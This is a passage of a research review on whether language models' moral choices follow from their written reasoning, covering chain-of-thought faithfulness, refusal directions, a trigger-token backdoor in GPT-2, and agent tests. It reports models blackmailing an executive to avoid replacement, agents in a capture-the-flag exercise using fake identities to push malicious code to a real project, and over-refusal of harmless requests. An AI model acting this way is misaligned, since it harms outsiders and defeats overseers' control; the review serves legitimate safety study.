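*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that a model has fixed before it starts writing. Such an answer may still come from deliberation. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that when a question is easy for a model, the chain of thought and the answer may both report what the model has already worked out. The paragraph about the medical note could then be accurate, even though deleting it would not change the answer.

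Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it decided the model's choice. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to justify answers it already had. Its training prompts contained the correct answer and a request for plausible reasoning, but it learned to write the same reasoning text that an ordinary model had trained on. Raters in Yuan and colleagues' experiment could often predict a model's decision from its reasoning, but that is not enough to show that the reasoning decided the choice.

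### Mature reasons from every model

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without learning to reason that way. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas: Kohlberg's story about Heinz and the drug, the trolley problem, and cases about a lifeboat, a doctor's honesty, stolen food and a broken promise. Each dilemma came in three versions, one asked directly, one with an instruction to reason step by step, and one with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They repeated each version three times, collected more than 600 responses, and had a language model sort the responses into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

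Kohlberg believed that people move through these stages in order as they mature, and that few reach the last. A person's stage depends on the kind of reason they give, not on their verdict. At Stage 1, someone might say that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because he would go to prison. At Stage 4, they might say he shouldn't because everyone has to obey the law, and at Stage 6, that he should because a life matters more than property.

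| Stage | What the reasoning appeals to | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Rights and social agreements | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' responses but only about 20% of people's. The lowest-scoring model averaged 5.00. Across all models, the average stage was 5.20 when they were asked directly, 5.48 when they reasoned step by step and 5.61 when they answered as a philosopher, but these differences were not statistically significant.

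Kasat and colleagues call their explanation "moral ventriloquism". The people and AI systems that grade answers in post-training tend to reward talk of dignity, rights and universal principles, so models learn to produce it in response to any dilemma. They also found that some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fit a lower stage, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B.

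### How well the claim holds up

The results are good evidence that models have a habitual way of talking about dilemmas. They are much weaker evidence about how models choose.

All six dilemmas are famous, and psychology textbooks often print sample answers to the Heinz story for each stage, so high scores may reflect recall. The comparison with people is also limited, because children progress from fear of punishment to principles over many years, while there is no reason to expect a model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy to pass through the early stages. The human baseline rests partly on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should spare, which did not sort anyone into Kohlberg's stages.

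No human graders checked the stages. The researchers compared three models as judges, whose average scores were close, between 5.35 and 5.47. But judges can give the same average while disagreeing about individual responses. The three models also had similar post-training, so they may give high scores to the same phrases, a problem that Kasat and colleagues acknowledge.

The most serious difficulty is that answers at the same stage can rest on different arguments. One Stage 5 answer might be based on a patient's right to the truth and another on a hungry person's claim to food. The researchers describe the models' responses as logically indistinguishable because the average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas. But the models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly always followed it in the doctor's. Other work also counts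 against a single fixed pattern of argument. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) covers more than 600 trolley scenarios, in which advanced models appealed more to duties when the scenario was balanced and more to consequences when it was not.

Moral decoupling depends on how the researchers classified choices. They recorded whether a model followed or broke a rule, and treated breaking it as the principled choice. But a doctor can coherently follow a rule for a highly principled reason, such as telling the truth out of respect for the patient. Overall, justification and choice were strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). This does not show that the justifications produced the choices, since the dilemma itself may have influenced both.

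Some of the figures in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also conflict. Kasat and colleagues measure the distance between the models' stages and people's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They give a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 in one place, but elsewhere put every model above 0.60, with an average of 0.71. The pooled percentages in the table give a divergence of about 0.36, although pooling the models tends to lower it. In one breakdown, only two models gave Stage 4 answers, in about 11% of cases each, which would make less than 2% overall instead of 10%. The exact figures are unreliable, but the main pattern holds because nearly all the answers are at Stage 5 or 6 whichever figures are used.

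*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people take when they think through a problem is itself a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. A model that has only learned the habit of asking who has a right to what may still reach a better decision by asking. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to change the written reasoning and see whether the choice changes.

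### Cutting and rewriting the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting chains of thought short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes into them. Models often gave the right answer anyway, which suggested that they had not needed the reasoning. Larger models depended on it less, probably because more of the questions were easy for them.

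The forum post on unfaithfulness compares inserting mistakes into a model's written reasoning to taking control of a man's voice, making him say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then letting him say for himself what language is spoken in Paris. If he says "French", the experimenter concludes that his stated reasoning did not determine his answer, which is true only because the reasoning was never his.

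Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used a model's own text instead. They studied how four open models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether to refuse harmful and harmless requests. They kept the first part of a chain of thought, generated eight final answers from it, and measured how much the answers disagreed as

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the chain, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what a steady 95–5 split would give.

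When a model has to answer as soon as its reasoning is cut off, this agreement does not prove that the remaining 80% of the reasoning has no effect on the answer. The model might refuse every time after 20% of its reasoning and comply every time after all of it, and the measure would be zero at both points. Ri and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They looked for places where the reasoning switched from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse, and generated 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after.

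Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained a switch, depending on the model. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the final answers already agreed. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. So in these models, written reasoning occasionally determines whether the model refuses, but the choice is usually settled early. The test would often miss a shift of ten percentage points when the answers were evenly split, so some of the switches without a significant effect may still have had a small one.

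Text that changes a model's choice does not necessarily help it tell cases apart. Ri and colleagues also tried placing a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 29% to 69%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. The researchers see this mainly as a general shift towards refusal. That is a little harsh, because the gap between the two rates widened from 8 to 20 points, and by a similar amount in Qwen3-8B. But the gap stayed the same in GPT-OSS-20B. Phi-4-Reasoning ended up refusing harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones, so in that model the reminder prompted refusals without helping it judge the request.

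Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied a similar method to the simulated company in which Lynch and colleagues had seen models resort to blackmail. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and had the model continue 100 times from each sentence. Models often restate an idea after an experimenter removes it, so the researchers repeated the process until the idea no longer reappeared.

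Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail, so they seem to have been justifications. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect, although a sentence about threatening to expose an affair is already close to stating the decision. A reader who trusted the chain of thought would have attributed the blackmail to a survival motive that apparently had little effect.

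The same experiments suggest that editing a model's reasoning by hand underestimates how much the reasoning influences its choice. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the models tended to ignore or quickly override them, and their choices changed little. When the inserted sentences had the same meaning but came from the model's own alternative continuations, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail disappeared completely.

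### Influences that go unmentioned

Other experiments leave the reasoning alone and add a hidden influence to the question. They test whether the model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what led to the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing features of a prompt could sway models whose chains of thought never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to questions for newer models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the models acknowledged the influence as little as 25% of the time.

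Young gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer from a leaked source. The study collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer the user would see. For hints involving unauthorised information, the figure was 62.7%. Studies that grade only the explanation in the final answer may therefore miss much of what a model considered. However, Young searched for keywords, and words like "source" or "evaluation" can appear for other reasons. Some models would also have chosen the wrong answer without the hint.

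A model may have weighed several considerations even if its explanation is unfaithful, meaning that something unmentioned influenced the answer. People also leave things out when they explain a difficult decision, because they are unaware of some influences and consider others too obvious to mention.

Models are more likely to mention a clue when they need to write out their working to use it. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hard mathematics problems that the models could not solve without a clue. Some clues stated the answer, and models often failed to mention these. Others required several steps of working. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complicated to use without writing, METR found only three in which a model might have concealed both the clue and its working.

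METR used an unusual prompt to make sure the models relied on the clues, and it tested them on mathematics rather than ethics. Still, the result helps to interpret moral cases where the written reasoning doesn't mention a relevant consideration. A model may need only a single step to recognize that an employee has consented, so it could give her consent full weight without mentioning it. A judgment that combines several people's claims over a long email thread is more likely to appear in the written reasoning.

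An influence can also shape a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues collected 40 questions on which a professor's hint had swayed a model towards a wrong answer, and for each question one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the opening sentences of that chain. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small decisions, such as which facts to recall and whether to stop and reconsider, and no single sentence accounted for the effect. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

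In this experiment the written reasoning helped produce the answer, even though it was unfaithful. The same could happen in an ethical decision. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose CVs differed only in names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. Chains of thought almost never mention such biases, but the names changed which arguments the model wrote, and some arguments, such as that a candidate was overqualified, strongly favoured rejection. A model can weigh each consideration and still be unfair if an irrelevant detail affects which considerations come up.

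### Stated values and chosen options

There is a different gap between the values a model states and the options it picks. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares answers to the PVQ-40, a standard questionnaire about personal values, with choices in concrete scenarios, and reports only a modest match in both people and models. This need not be hypocrisy, because someone who values both loyalty and honesty may still have to choose between them, and a general questionnaire doesn't establish which should take priority.

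Written reasoning alone does not seem to close the gap between the values models state and what they say. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models state their values, reason about a situation and then write what they would say in it. Across 4,941 scenarios, their words often failed to match their stated values even after explicit reasoning. Having other models check and rewrite the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

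In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) made the comparison much tighter by asking a model both to judge a case and to act in it. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency wait, which is 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital gets a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose to report 38. When told that it was Dana and had to reply with a single letter, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

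Reblitz-Richardson concentrated on scenarios in which OLMo had a clear judgment but took the forbidden option at least 15% of the time. In 19% of these, OLMo usually did what it had judged wrong. With the temptation removed, it still did so in 10%. One reason is that OLMo reasoned before judging but not before acting, so the comparison partly measures the effect of reasoning. The 19% figure also overstates how common such failures are, because the selection favours them.

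In a further experiment, the model could write up to 512 tokens before acting, either reasoning about what was at stake or restating the situation without evaluating it. Having the model write in both conditions is a control that most comparisons with and without thinking mode lack. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the forbidden option by about 8 points in OLMo and 35 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with restating the situation. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OLMo rarely finished its reasoning within the limit and Llama usually did.

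The length of the text therefore cannot explain the whole effect of reasoning. But the instructions also differed, and the request to reason may itself have acted as a cue, as it seemed to in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. In OLMo, adding a sentence to the restatement that named the relevant norm, without reasoning about it, produced about a third of the effect. However, reasoning limited to 64 tokens had no clear effect on OLMo, so the request alone was probably not enough.

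In nearly all of these scenarios, following the rule was also the less harmful option. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 264 more scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let someone who isn't present suffer a loss. The model could follow the procedure, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the person responsible for approval, which would be too late to help.

Reasoning made all three models in this test less likely to prevent the loss. GPT-OSS-20B broke the procedure in 54% of scenarios when it answered directly and in 25% after reasoning. It switched between breaking and following the procedure in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to following it. OLMo also followed the procedure more often after reasoning. Llama shifted mostly towards contacting the approver, and its shift was only about a seventh as large as in the original scenarios. The absent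 person's loss may have had some influence on Llama's choices, though the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways.

Reasoning made OLMo and GPT-OSS more likely to follow the stated rule, whether or not the rule protected anyone. This resembles Cushman's suggestion that a mental step can become habitual, in this case bringing the rule to mind. A more charitable interpretation is that a model's reasoning might sensibly lead it not to override an approval procedure on its own authority. Reblitz-Richardson, who checked ten of the scenarios by hand, chose to break the procedure in nine of them.

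## What measurements inside the network show

A model processes the whole request before it writes its first word. Researchers with access to its weights can record and alter this computation. This lets them study direct answers, which contain no written reasoning, and look for signs that a model has recognised something it never mentions.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. OLMo-3-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so a researcher can treat each list as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Requests that have something in common often lie close together in this space.

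A direction is a line of movement through the space. To find one for harmfulness, a researcher can average the activations h for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

The further a new request's activations lie along the direction v, the more they resemble those of harmful requests. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict something from activations, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it.

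A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. For example, a probe might detect that an employee has consented to sharing her medical note, even though the model refuses to forward the note whether or not she consents. To learn whether that information affects the choice, a researcher has to change the activations but not the prompt and see whether the choice changes. Adding a direction to the activations tests whether it can produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both interventions can mislead if they push the activations far outside their usual range.

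### How deep safety training goes

In 2024, two findings suggested that safety training produced little more than a reflex. The first came from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, who compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after post-training. They measured how much the probabilities of the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

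D = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability that the post-trained model gives token x, and Q(x) is the base model's. The divergence, D, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the post-trained model gives them 95% and 5% while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. With natural logarithms, D is about 1.99. If the post-trained model instead gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 55% and 45%, D is about 0.005.

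Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence at each position in harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. It was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Post-training had mostly changed how the models began their answers, and had little effect on how they would continue a harmful answer they had already begun.

Beginning a model's response with a refusal is usually enough to make it refuse. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had been through safety training, so each was continuing a refusal in the usual way.

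In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that training concentrates on the opening of a refusal because the later words are fairly predictable and so teach the model less. When a model learns from an example, the push towards each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. But p levelled off at around 0.5 in the base models they measured, so the later tokens still got about half the push of a completely unexpected token. Predictability is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Another cause, according to Qi and colleagues, is that training examples hardly ever show a model abandoning a harmful answer partway through.

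More recent work has confirmed the pattern but also shown that developers can change it. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, and the effect persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learned to write an assessment before deciding whether to refuse, and the changes from training spread across the assessment instead of concentrating in the first few tokens.

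A refusal that depends on its opening words is like a habit in that it may not occur without the usual cue. But the position of the change does not reveal how the model decided, because a direct answer gives the whole decision in its first word or two, whether it came from a reflex or from weighing the case.

### The refusal direction

The other finding from 2024 concerned what produces that first word. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found in each one a direction that largely governed refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

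The added activity may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then found a reason for, much as Haidt's participants did for their verdicts.

A single direction now seems too simple an explanation of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of request, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The refusal directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With the direction for unsafe requests removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that posed other kinds of problem. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal.

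Yet adding any of Joad and colleagues' directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Like the *OR-Bench* results, this shared effect suggests a general readiness to refuse.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed refusal directions from four reasoning models. Harmful answers increased less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The reasoning models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on harmless reasoning tasks, so refusal was harder to separate from their other abilities.

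Yamaguchi and colleagues also examined requests for which different chains of thought led to different decisions. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the decision. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to refusal every time and the other to compliance almost every time, so the model seems to have been responding to a verbal cue. The decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies. The researchers chose these requests because the reasoning affected the decision, so the results provide little evidence of how often it does.

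### Recognising harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent harm separately from refusal, which they would not do if safety training had taught them only to refuse. The study compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply.

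The model's activations at the end of a request clustered by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model went on to accept or refuse it. This held even for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents internally as harmless. This is close to the definition of habit, because the refusal persists without the reason for it.

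To test whether the harmfulness and refusal representations have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". The models answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

The cake result alone is ambiguous, because the refusal direction may favour negative words and so keep the answer at "No" regardless of how the model judges the cake request. The results for a request to make a bomb are clearer. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", meaning that the request could not cause harm. The model would be unlikely to answer this way if the direction had made it judge the request more harmful. In a forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*,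 a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the direction may simply trigger the words of a refusal.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this separation in 15 models. They took requests that one model refused and another answered, and checked whether each model's activations predicted its own decision. Their measure is

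Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

where π(A) is the probability that a request model A refused gets a higher score from A's activations than one it answered, and π(B) is the same for model B. If both models' scores reflect only a shared sense of which requests look bad, Π is zero. It was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The activations at the end of the request therefore say little about whether that particular model will refuse, as Zhao and colleagues' account implies. The separation is not equally sharp throughout the network, however. According to *HARC* (2026), the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closely linked in the middle layers and most distinct in the late ones.

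A separate representation of harm could still be superficial. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 2,248 reworded requests, in which harmful ones sounded innocent and harmless ones sounded alarming. They scored each method of detecting harm by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues' method scored 0.65, while a simple classifier that counted words and phrases scored 0.75. Better probes reached 0.81, but so did a classifier given only the text. Much of what looks like an understanding of harm may therefore be a response to wording. The main exception was harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where one probe clearly beat a comparable text classifier in all 15 models.

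A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the chains of thought of several reasoning models. In the less safe models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. The probe had learned to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from answers to ordinary ones, so its high scores may partly reflect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

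The causal evidence is stronger. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more often. These models seem to have been able to refuse, but something in the later processing overrode that ability.

### Moral concepts and the decision to refuse

Moral judgment involves more than harm. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns that moral foundations theory treats as basic. They studied the base and post-trained versions of seven models, which had 7 to 70 billion weights.

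For each of five moral concerns, researchers used about 200 short scenarios to find a direction, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every base model, all five directions distinguished posts relevant to their concern from other posts, though some did so only slightly better than chance. The models had therefore learned these distinctions from ordinary text. Post-training strengthened the distinction for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

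Yu and colleagues then added or subtracted each direction while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted steadily as expected. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layer in each model partly by how steadily the answers shifted. A direction derived from text about care might also raise agreement with statements about care by making the topic more prominent. The experiment shows that these representations can influence what a model says it values, but not that the model uses them when it decides what to do.

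*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests more directly which parts of a model's moral knowledge affect refusal. The study used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as planning to embezzle an employer's money and planning to manage it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson transferred activity from one request to the other in OLMo-3-7B and measured the change in the model's internal signals for refusal and moral judgment. The next step was to transfer only the part of the activity along a set of moral directions, gradually enlarging the set.

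| Moral directions included | Share of the effect on moral judgment reproduced | Share of the effect on refusal reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Including more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. So OLMo seems to have moral knowledge that affects how it judges a case but has little effect on whether it refuses. Its training history also supports this, since its moral directions formed during pretraining, while most of the refusal direction was created in post-training.

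The sample is small, and the confidence interval for one measure of the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. In one test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most clearly ill-intentioned requests, which makes it an odd model to use for general claims about refusal.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. When Reblitz-Richardson removed Llama's refusal direction, its accuracy on moral judgments fell from 75% to 60%, whereas OLMo's barely changed. Refusal in Llama therefore appears to draw on broader moral content. GPT-OSS-20B differed from both models because arguments in its chain of thought, even bad ones, could reverse its decision. An incriminating analysis led it to refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and an exonerating one led it to answer six of ten harmful requests, or five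 when he repeated the test.

OLMo and Llama differ this much despite being similar in size, so it would be unwise to assume that either resembles a frontier model. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion weights, and the largest had 72 billion. Outside researchers can rarely take such measurements in the leading commercial models because the companies do not release the weights.

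### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps. An ordinary model turns its internal state into a token at each step and then reads that token back, whereas a continuous thought model feeds the internal state itself into the next step. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) notes that one such model, CODI, matched written chains of thought on a standard set of school mathematics problems with less than a third as many tokens. A model can therefore carry out several steps of reasoning that no reader could follow, which is another reason not to assume that a model hasn't deliberated because it wrote no reasoning.

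Ramjee extended the idea to moral situations with MoralChain, a collection of 12,000 social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. He first trained GPT-2, a very small model with 124 million weights, on written reasoning, then gradually replaced the sentences with internal states. He also taught it to respond to two artificial trigger tokens, one meant to start immoral reasoning and another that allowed that reasoning to affect the answer.

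The model chose the moral action more than 91% of the time with no trigger or with either trigger alone, but only 12.4% of the time with both. Ramjee trained probes to distinguish the model's internal states with both triggers from those with only the second, then tested whether the probes could distinguish the first trigger alone from no trigger. The model's answers were almost equally moral in these two conditions, yet the probe for the first of the six internal steps distinguished the conditions with 89.4% accuracy. The probe for the last step was 58.3% accurate. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral and then suppressing it.

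The probes may simply have detected a fading trace of the first trigger, which was present in every case they had to identify, in both training and testing. The immoral answers were also habits in the simplest sense, since two meaningless tokens produced them. Hidden steps, like written ones, can contain reflexes as well as reasoning.

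## What agents did in unfamiliar settings

In most experiments on moral judgment, a model only has to say what it or somebody else should do. An agent has to act on its choice by running programs, sending emails and reacting to the results, sometimes over thousands of steps. The good conduct that a model learned by answering questions may not carry over to this work.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

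The best-known early test of agents is a honeypot test, a simulated situation used to see whether a model will take an unethical way to reach its goal. Lynch and colleagues published it at Anthropic in 2025. The model managed a company's email under instructions that gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry. It could learn from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with another model and that he was having an affair, but nobody told it to use the affair.

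Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical, then argued that the threat of replacement left them no better option. These passages are poor evidence of motive, because Macar and colleagues later found that removing statements about survival had almost no effect on whether a model chose blackmail.

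Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test, and it credits changes in training. A perfect score is hard to interpret, because the scenario has been public since 2025 and a model may recognise it. A model could also have learned not to blackmail executives without learning much about how to treat people in general. A better test would be a situation that no developer had prepared the model for, and one arose by accident in the summer of 2026.

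### An attack on strangers

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set seven models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

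The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. It was therefore relying on the models' own habits or judgment to keep them within the exercise.

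Some of the instructions also mistakenly put the intended route to the data off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. In the most serious run, it tried permitted methods first and turned to the software project when they failed. Impossible tasks may well push a model towards breaking rules, but AISI points out that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

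### Facts that changed the answer but not the action

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, like the agent in the planned-value example that cares about victims but wrongly thinks there probably isn't a victim. In that case, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

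In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. Each suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.

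The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In one, Mythos 5 resumed its task for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. In the other, the researchers asked it directly about its situation, for example whether continuing would harm a real person. Mythos 5 had the same information both times, so missing information could not explain any difference between what it did and what it said.

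After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even when given all 16 clarifications. Only 25 runs had all 16, so if the true rate of continuing were 97%, there would be nearly a 50% chance of seeing it continue in all 25. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. These two caveats account for little of the difference between the model's answers and its actions.

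The researchers then kept the 16 clarifications and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning, and I agree, but the other 22 runs are just as informative. The prohibition usually stopped the attack, although the relevant facts in the clarifications had not, and a model that was weighing the harm to the maintainer would not have needed the prohibition.

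Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm a real person. The six were Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A question that mentions harm to real people may itself prompt the cautious answer.

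Every run began from a summary of Mythos 5's work, so the other models also inherited a plan they had not made. A model that would never have started such an attack might still continue one that it appears to have started. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether models stop an attack already under way than about whether they would start one.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. METR found that models often leave out of their written reasoning what they can use without writing it down. The models may therefore have recognised the harm in the other runs without mentioning it, but if they did, it didn't stop them from attacking.

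### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

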